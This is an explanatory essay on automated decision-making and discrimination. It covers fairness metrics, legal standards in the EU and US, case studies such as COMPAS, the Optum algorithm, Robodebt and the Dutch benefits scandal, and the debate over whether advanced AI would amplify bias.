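# Advanced AI, Automated Decisions and the Risk of Discrimination

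## Automated decisions, discrimination and advanced AI

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to produce the scores or recommendations on which those decisions are based. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explained that banks can use it to decide who may borrow and at what interest rate, employers to select job applicants, and public bodies to plan policing or check who qualifies for housing assistance. Some of these systems have treated women, ethnic minorities and other groups unfairly. Some people claim that general-purpose or superintelligent AI would make such discrimination worse. People who argue over that claim often misunderstand each other, because "discrimination" has several legal and statistical meanings and "worse" can also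 mean different things.

### Scores, recommendations and decisions

A loan application shows how an automated decision can be separated into a score, a recommendation and a final decision. The score is a number, such as the applicant's estimated chance of repaying. Comparing the score with a cut-off gives a recommendation to lend or to refuse. The final decision changes the applicant's position, because the bank either signs the contract or turns the applicant away. A single program may do all of this, or a credit agency may sell the score to a lender whose employee makes the decision.

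It can then be hard to tell who made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court handling her case saw a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, said it made no decision. This mattered because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated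 decision when a lender relies heavily on it to grant or refuse a contract.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further, covering predictions, rankings, scores and recommendations used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). One practical argument for the broad definition is that an employee who receives a computed recommendation may lack the time, context or skill to do more than approve it. For that reason, Zuiderveen Borgesius considered many of the risks of discrimination similar for fully and partly automated decisions.

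### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. US law has long distinguished two forms of discrimination against such groups. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) manual for its bank examiners, gives a lending example of each.

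Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. In the manual's example, a lender offered a credit card with a limit of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30, and $1,500 to applicants over 30. The lender broke the law by basing the limit on age, and no proof of prejudice against young people was needed.

Disparate impact means that a rule is neutral on its face but burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. It does not require intent to discriminate. For example, a lender might refuse to make any home loan below $60,000. This minimum applies to everyone but shuts out more minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. That disparity alone does not prove a violation. The examiner next looks for a business necessity behind the rule, which must be real and not speculative.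 Even a necessary rule can be unlawful if another rule would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

Federal regulators have since turned against disparate impact. The FDIC now looks only for disparate treatment, as the bankers' association ICBA's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025) reported. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, declared that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability; the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the change. The new wording still forbids using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied it with that intention. This matters for software because a program can disadvantage a group through a pattern that no one put there on purpose. Disparate-impact claims survive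 for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other credit under some state laws, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer group that opposes the rule. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a new suit against the rule on October 29.

### Three measures of fairness

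Computer scientists usually look for unfairness using statistics. Suppose a bank scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The score is the estimated chance of repayment, simplified here to either 90 or 40 per cent. The bank lends to everyone with a 90 and refuses everyone with a 40. The last two columns show whether the applicants would repay if all of them got the loan, which a real bank never learns about the people it refuses.

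| Group | Score | Bank's decision | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Lend | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| A | 40 | Refuse | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 90 | Lend | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 40 | Refuse | 60 | 24 | 36 |

The simplest measure is equal approval rates. The bank approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the outcome being predicted. Here, 80% of group A would repay, against 60% of group B. That difference is only 20 points, but the cut-off doubles it by turning a graded score into a yes or a no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likens this measure to the legal idea of disparate impact, although a court would also ask whether the gap was justified.

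A lending system has equal error rates, which researchers call equalised odds, if it wrongly refuses and wrongly lends at the same rates in each group. Among people who would repay, the bank refuses 8 of 80 in group A (10%) and 24 of 60 in group B (40%). Among people who would default, it lends to 8 of 20 in group A (40%) and 4 of 40 in group B (10%). So reliable borrowers in group B are four times as likely as those in group A to be refused, and unreliable borrowers in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a loan.

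The same bank meets the standard that a given score should be equally reliable for both groups. Among applicants who score 90, 72 of 80 in group A and 36 of 40 in group B would repay, which is 90% in both groups. Among those who score 40, 8 of 20 in group A and 24 of 60 in group B would repay, which is 40% in both. This equality is usually called predictive parity. When the percentages also match the scores, as they do here, researchers call it calibration within groups.

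A bank facing a complaint would cite the reliability of its score, while a refused applicant from group B who would have repaid would cite the error rates, and both would have their figures right. ProPublica, a news organisation, had the same dispute in 2016 with the defenders of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Computer scientists soon proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for each group and also have the same error rates for each.

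Philosophers disagree about which measure captures fairness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires. Without it, a score of 90 could be evidence of one chance of repayment for an applicant in group A and another for an applicant in group B. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for Black and white applicants, or for men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other grouping unless it predicts perfectly. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look at how a decision-maker trades one kind of mistake against the other. They treat a difference in this trade-off between groups as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not care about them equally. In the table, the bank wrongly refuses one good borrower for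 every bad loan it makes in group A, compared with six for every bad loan in group B.

### From a bank's algorithm to general AI

Fairness research developed around single-purpose predictors, programs that estimate one thing about one kind of case. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes how a bank could build one. The bank collects data on past borrowers, including whether they repaid, and software searches the data for correlations. The result is a model of the form "a person with these four characteristics has a 5% chance of not repaying". The bank can show that figure to an employee or let the program grant and refuse loans by itself.

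A system's target is the quantity it predicts, which may differ from what the decision is supposed to be about. An employer that wants good workers might settle for predicting who will rarely be late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this choice puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Another problem is proxies, which are permitted pieces of information that reveal something about a protected characteristic. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and so can a combination of details that seem meaningless individually, such as a model of car, a postcode and a range of birth years. The remaining data can therefore still reveal race after race itself has been removed.

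That problem appeared early in the literature on advanced AI. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is better known for its later pages on machines with moral status and machines more intelligent than people, but it opens with a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily, and in a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the bank used a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a more transparent method, such as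 a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the algorithm relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Under the CFPB's 2026 reading of credit law, the applicant would have to sue under the Fair Housing Act or a state statute instead, because nobody at the bank intended addresses to stand in for race.

The chapter then turns from the bank's algorithm to artificial general intelligence, which would handle a much wider range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not even play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that it is fairly easy to imagine what might go wrong with a system that has one job. A system that works across thousands of situations will meet some that neither its designers nor its users foresaw, and no one can check its behaviour in all of them beforehand. They conclude that inspecting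 a general AI's behaviour case by case would give less assurance, but they do not infer that it would discriminate more than the bank's algorithm.

Earlier AI systems that matched human performance did so in a single domain, but language models can be used in many. A language model is a general-purpose AI system trained mainly on text, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents. A loan officer can paste an application into a model that was not built for lending, ask whether to approve it, and then have the same model propose an interest rate and draft the letter. A recruiter elsewhere can use that model to rank CVs. The target is whatever the user's request implies, and a change of wording may change the answer. A traditional credit model uses a fixed list of variables, which an auditor can check one by one. A language model takes in free text, where a name, a school, a dialect or a year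 of parental leave can each act as a proxy for group membership. It may also return a verdict without a score, and there is often no record of later outcomes to check it against. Calibration cannot be measured in those cases, so researchers often use paired audits, which submit cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name.

The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Many of these models also run as agentic systems, in which a person sets a goal and the system works out the steps with little human involvement. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, so predictions about how one would treat loan applicants have to rest on the record of deployed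 systems, tests of current models, simulations, theorems or expert opinion.

### Three senses of amplification

The claim that advanced AI would amplify discrimination can mean that gaps between groups would widen. In the loan table, the approval gap might grow from 40 points to 50. It can also mean that discrimination would affect more people. If ten banks with similar applicants all adopted the same score, they would wrongly refuse 240 good borrowers from group B instead of 24, even though the gaps between groups would stay the same. Or it can mean that discrimination would last longer, because a biased system stays in use for decades or passes its errors on to the systems that replace it.

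These changes need not go together. If a better model halves wrongful refusals in group B, from 24 per hundred applicants to 12, and spreads from one bank to ten, each with a hundred group B applicants, the model's wrongful refusals rise from 24 to 120. Whether discrimination has increased depends on how many people the other nine banks wrongly refused before. If loan officers wrongly refused 30 people at each of those banks, the total across all ten has fallen from 294 to 120. If they wrongly refused 5 at each, it has risen from 69 to 120.

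Totals also don't show how refusals are distributed among applicants. When banks make different mistakes, a good borrower rejected by one can try the next. Under a monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors, the next bank rejects the borrower too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined an applicant whose seemingly excellent application no bank in the world will approve, for reasons nobody can discover. Such errors can also persist through a feedback loop. A bank sees repayments only from people it lends to, so it has no evidence that the 24 reliable borrowers it refused in group B would have repaid. If it trains its next model on its own loan records, its old decisions shape the new data and can preserve a mistake about a group long after the bank has retired the original model.

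## The view that present failures deserve the attention

Some researchers answer the claim about advanced AI by pointing to software that courts, hospitals and welfare agencies already use. They argue that it has harmed people whose names are known, that much of the software was simple, and that attention belongs on the organisations that sold and used it. Much of their evidence comes from five cases. In two, the main fault probably lay in the data. In the other three, it lay in what the system was built to predict, the rule it applied, or the institution that acted on the result.

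### COMPAS and the record of arrests

COMPAS is a scoring program that the American company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to courts and prisons. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered its questionnaire when the jail booked them. The program rated their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the scores drew on 137 questions, such as whether a parent had ever gone to prison. None were about race. Equivant later objected, in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to academic critics, that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

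ProPublica's reporters described pairs of defendants. In one pair, Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8, and Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery who had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools, scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. A reporter can always find a striking pair, so the statistics matter more. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched those scored before trial to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts below, in which "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

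| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score, and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe defended the program by pointing to the third row, where a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica accepted that figure but replied that the first two rows showed who was harmed by the program's mistakes. The two sides disagreed in the same way as the bank and the refused borrower in the loan example, and a theorem about base rates explains why both sides could be right. In a law review article analysing the exchange, Hamilton describes the choice of which error to report as one of the strategies the two sides used against each other.

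The data had a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended, but dropped them if they had not. This left over 40% more reoffenders in the dataset than there should have been and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake does not change the best-known finding, because the 45% and 23% in the first row come only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added only reoffenders. It did inflate the third row, on which Northpointe relied, because some of the extra reoffenders had medium or high scores.

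ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjustment for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This is weaker evidence than the raw counts because the adjustment sorted people into three age bands, and age differences within a band could still be mistaken for an effect of race.

Both sides treated a new arrest as proof of a new crime. If the police watch one group more closely, they will arrest more of its members for the same conduct, and their records will overstate how often that group offends. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an early example of software that inherited a distortion from its data. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applicants based on past admission files. The people who had selected those earlier students were apparently biased against women and people with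 an immigrant background, and the program repeated their choices. Distorted data is also the most likely fault in COMPAS, but nobody can measure how large the distortion is, because no register exists of crimes that led to no arrest.

A second fault was easier to fix. Among people with high scores, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated the danger that women posed. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

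The effect of the scores on sentences is a separate matter from their accuracy. In *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county introduced COMPAS. Judges became less likely to confine people with low scores and more likely to confine people with high ones. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened, which is amplification in the first sense. Other changes in the county over the same years could partly explain either trend.

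Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and his plea deal called for one year in jail. After seeing his COMPAS scores, a Wisconsin judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that length if he had not seen the scores.

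These failures have not been generally corrected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting COMPAS as long as the score does not determine the sentence. *United States of America*, the Blavatnik School of Government's survey of technology in the justice system, still lists COMPAS among the tools American courts use before trial and at sentencing.

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

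The second case had a clear cause and a tested remedy. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many systems choose patients with an algorithm from Optum, a company in the UnitedHealth group. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that it reached about 100 million people. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a hospital where patients who scored above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

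Cost is a poor measure of illness when people have unequal access to care. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients appeared healthier than they were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later article on the case, calls this label bias, which means that the recorded outcome is a proxy for the real one and its error differs between groups.

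The hospital gave Obermeyer and colleagues the algorithm's inputs and scores along with data on patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. To see how this affected admissions, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those receiving extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

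The researchers took their results to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. The change removed 84% of the bias by PBS's account and 86% by Chicago Booth's. Within days of publication, New York regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Finding a remedy was quick once someone had looked, but the hospital had scored these patients four to six years before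 the public heard of the problem. Patients who are never called by a care programme also receive no refusal that they could complain about.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used no machine learning. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, while the tax office holds annual figures. From 2015 the government divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work and then spends six months on benefits with no income. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would treat her truthful reports of zero as false and calculate a debt. She would then have to disprove it, often with payslips several years old.

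Robodebt's rule failed for anyone whose income varied, so casual workers and students were especially likely to receive a false debt. The rule contained no protected characteristic, and no court decided whether it burdened one protected group more than another, so Robodebt is better evidence of automated injustice than of discrimination in the legal sense. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing such debts.

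Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against the method in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using it. It conceded only in November 2019, when a recipient, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court, and it announced refunds the following May. A programmer could have corrected the arithmetic in an afternoon, but the delay came because officials and ministers kept a profitable rule in place after lawyers had told them it was unsound.

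From the mid-2000s, the Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefit system. It applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had missed a small part of her own contribution, or filled in a form wrongly, might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some lost custody of their children.

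In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began to score applications with a risk model that adjusted itself to past cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used citizenship directly, rather than through a proxy, as one of its indicators, and gave applicants who were not Dutch citizens a higher risk score. A civil servant then examined the highest-scoring applications without learning why the model had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

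The number of families the model harmed is difficult to establish because human fraud teams selected many of them. One team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, many of whom had a migration background. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the decisions from 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, along with two members of parliament, exposed the rest of the scandal over the next two years. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Without the model, the authority would still have demanded ruinous sums from innocent people, but the model helped determine which people and made foreigners more likely to be selected.

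### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Amsterdam's city government had watched this scandal and set out to do better. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), written with Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*, follows the resulting system, Smart Check. It was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more genuine errors. The developers chose a type of model whose workings they could inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, sex and postcode. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

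The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. A first test showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no information on nationality. The developers gave different weights to the training cases, and the gap shrank. In 2023 they tried the system for three months on about 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city's caseworkers would have but found no more errors. It was also now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project that November.

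The fault again lay in the data, specifically in the assumption that a correction fitted to old cases would hold for new applicants. Chance may also explain some of the reversal, since there were 1,600 applications and far fewer flags. Few of the people affected suffered more than an unnecessary investigation. Amsterdam's was the only one of the five organisations to discover its own failure, and it took months where the others took years, because it had decided beforehand what it would measure and what result would end the pilot.

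### The argument from known harms

Scandals are a biased sample of automated decisions, because people rarely investigate a system that draws no complaints. Other research on American risk scores is less damning. In 2016 Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied the score that federal probation officers use, with data on about 34,000 offenders. Black offenders had higher scores on average, but the researchers concluded that bias did not explain the difference. Such research was also scarce. When Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013, they found that most had been through only one or two validation studies, frequently by the tools' own developers, and Desmarais found no substantial research on racial bias. The five cases therefore show that automated decisions can do serious and lasting harm, but they do not show how often this happens.

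That is enough to support the first step in the argument, which is moral. Brisha Borden, Paul Zilly and the 433,000 Australians with unlawful debts are real people. A regulator who spends an hour on such people can foresee the result, whereas nobody knows what a superintelligent decision-maker would do or whether anyone will build one.

The second step is that much of this software does not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, open with Brian Russell, who went bankrupt after Michigan's automated system falsely accused him of unemployment fraud, one of more than 20,000 such cases. They argue that policymakers, journalists and ethicists tend to accept a vendor's claims and debate whether it is right to use so powerful a tool before asking whether it works as promised. They sort the failures into tasks that no software could perform, mistakes in design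 and construction, breakdowns after a system goes into use, and exaggerated or false claims to buyers. If a product is defective, consumer protection and liability law already offer ways to act without first settling what fairness means.

The argument from broken software covers only some of the record, because software can work and still be unfair. Robodebt fits the description of broken software completely, and COMPAS fits it partly. Only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes were charged with one in the next two years. The health-care algorithm doesn't fit, since it predicted costs well and discriminated as a result.

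Parts of this view have also held up better than others. General-purpose models have improved enormously since 2022, and scepticism about what AI can do in general now has little support. But the systems that decide about people are often a different kind of software. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cite an inventory they made with colleagues of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as the risk of crime or of child maltreatment. Most relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and a small set of hand-picked variables. None used the architecture behind today's language models. Progress at the leading laboratories does not improve the tool used to assess a defendant in a county that still relies on regression. This argument for attending to present failures will weaken as employers and agencies replace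 the old tools with language models, which has already begun in recruitment.

Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise present harms, but for a different reason. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change more slowly than technology does. They think people can remain in control of AI throughout, and that superintelligence is a poor basis for policy. They count entrenched discrimination among the risks that will matter even if the rest of their account is right, and they want institutions that can withstand many kinds of failure. A reader who expects much faster change can accept their account of today's systems and still reject their priorities.

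In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of a family of futurist movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They say companies talk about safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability, while their products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Gebru and Torres recommend narrow systems with a defined purpose, because engineers can specify what such a system should do and test whether it does it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom they criticise, had also observed that general systems are hard to check, but concluded that the subject needed more study.

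The genealogy bears on people's motives, but it doesn't show whether a general system would discriminate, since someone with bad motives may still describe a real danger. The point about accountability is stronger. In each of the five cases, an organisation chose the system and could withdraw it, and the people affected could name that organisation, as the applicants now suing the hiring-software company Workday have done. With a forecast about superintelligence, there is no one to hold accountable today.

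Yet the delays in these cases also support preparing early. The Dutch parents waited more than a decade for redress, and the Australians more than four years, even though any competent auditor could have understood the systems involved. Those who want to anticipate harms from advanced AI reply that institutions this slow should start preparing before the next system is in place.

### Testing the distraction claim

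The claim that talk of superintelligence takes attention away from present harms is an empirical one, and it is stronger than the claim that those harms deserve attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise it as the view that a focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people, and puts off justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

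In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then asked how worried the participants were about various dangers, including biased systems. Reading about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

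These results are strong evidence against the idea that the public has a limited amount of worry, so that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. They are less informative about legislators and funders, whom the critics mainly have in mind. A survey respondent can worry about every danger at once, but a legislator has a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that pays for one researcher cannot spend the same money on another. Reading headlines once in an experiment also differs from following years of news coverage. Nobody has run a comparable test on budgets or legislative time, so the claim remains plausible but unproven for funders and governments.

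Roytburg and Miller's one piece of evidence about policy is their claim that major international reports on AI safety have concentrated on control and existential risk and largely neglected bias. Their example is the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, but that report has a section on bias beside its section on loss of control. A reader may think the bias section too short, but the example does not show that attention to loss of control has displaced attention to bias.

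### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Two groups of academics disagree about which AI problems deserve attention. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use, while those in AI safety study how to keep highly capable systems reliable and under human control. If the two groups work separately, knowledge about discrimination may not reach the people who build and test the most advanced models.

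Roytburg and Miller measured the separation through co-authorship. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author as purely safety, purely ethics, or mixed, based on the keywords in that author's papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. The figure would be about 50% if authors in the two pure camps had chosen co-authors at random.

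The 83.1% figure probably covers fewer researchers than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own group. These percentages yield exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation omits every collaboration involving a mixed author. So the safety and ethics groups rarely write together, but mixed authors, who belong to neither group, make up 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the network.

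Other results in the study also point to a modest divide. Roytburg and Miller stress that a few people connect the two sides, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general structure of the co-authorship network. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

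For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns alongside their own without debating them, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but only 1.48% of ethics papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the articles by Raji and colleagues and by Gebru and Torres as examples of such confrontation.

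Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the disagreement, but their 95.4% also includes papers that simply have another subject, such as a method for making image classifiers robust. Specialists in most sciences would score much the same. The ratings are also approximate. The two researchers checked 272 of them by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model's ratings, then more closely after reading its explanations and revising some of their own judgements. The count does show that open hostility is rare in the published literature, whatever the tone on social media.

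Papers that engage with the other field or combine the two sets of concerns address discrimination, exclusion or toxic output as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42% to 50%, compared with 35%), but they less often offer ways to measure or reduce unfair outcomes (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). These differences are consistent across the three groups, but none is statistically significant on its own. Neither study tracked funding, so neither can show whether safety research has grown at the expense of fairness research.

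Some problems belong fully to neither field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that engaged with both fields and dealt with failures arising among many AI systems at once, including cases where systems built from the same components fail together. A monoculture among lenders would produce this kind of failure.

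## The view that advanced AI would amplify discrimination

People who expect advanced AI to make discrimination worse usually accept the evidence from COMPAS, the health-care algorithm and the Dutch benefits scandal. They argue that institutions that were slow to correct simple software will hand more decisions to systems that are harder to check. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Institutions will delegate more decisions to AI.
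2. The systems they use are biased against some groups.
3. Making the systems more capable does not remove the bias.
4. Many institutions share the same models, which repeat the same errors about the same people.
5. The outcomes of biased decisions become training data for later systems.
6. The resulting discrimination is hard to detect and to reverse.

If all six premises are true, delegation and shared models would expose more people to discrimination, retraining on biased outcomes would widen the gaps between groups, and slow detection would make discrimination last longer. The premise about capability matters most, because if systems lost their biases as they became more capable, delegation and shared models would spread fairer decisions instead.

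Two articles supply much of the argument. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) covers every premise except the one about capability, though it has little on shared models. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on delegation and the difficulty of controlling what people have delegated.

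### The evidence for the premises

Institutions have strong reasons to delegate decisions to AI. Bohdal and colleagues point to tight budgets and to staff shortages in fields such as social work and transport. Chan and colleagues add that a company whose AI needs less supervision can operate more cheaply than its competitors, and that armed forces may fear rivals that act without waiting for a human decision. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, cites Census Bureau figures for US companies with 250 or more employees. The share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, compared with 22% of all US businesses. These figures cover AI use in general, so they do not show how many companies let AI make decisions about people.

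Bohdal and colleagues base their claim that the systems are biased on deployed software and tests of it. Besides COMPAS and the health-care algorithm, they cite an investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that applicants of colour were 40% to 80% more likely than white applicants to be refused a mortgage. They also cite software that missed disease more often in the chest X-rays of under-served patients, and face-analysis programs that performed much worse on Black women than on white men. These examples all involve specialised tools. They mention language models such as GPT-4 mainly to say that the models' text should be free of prejudice and their safeguards should work in every language.

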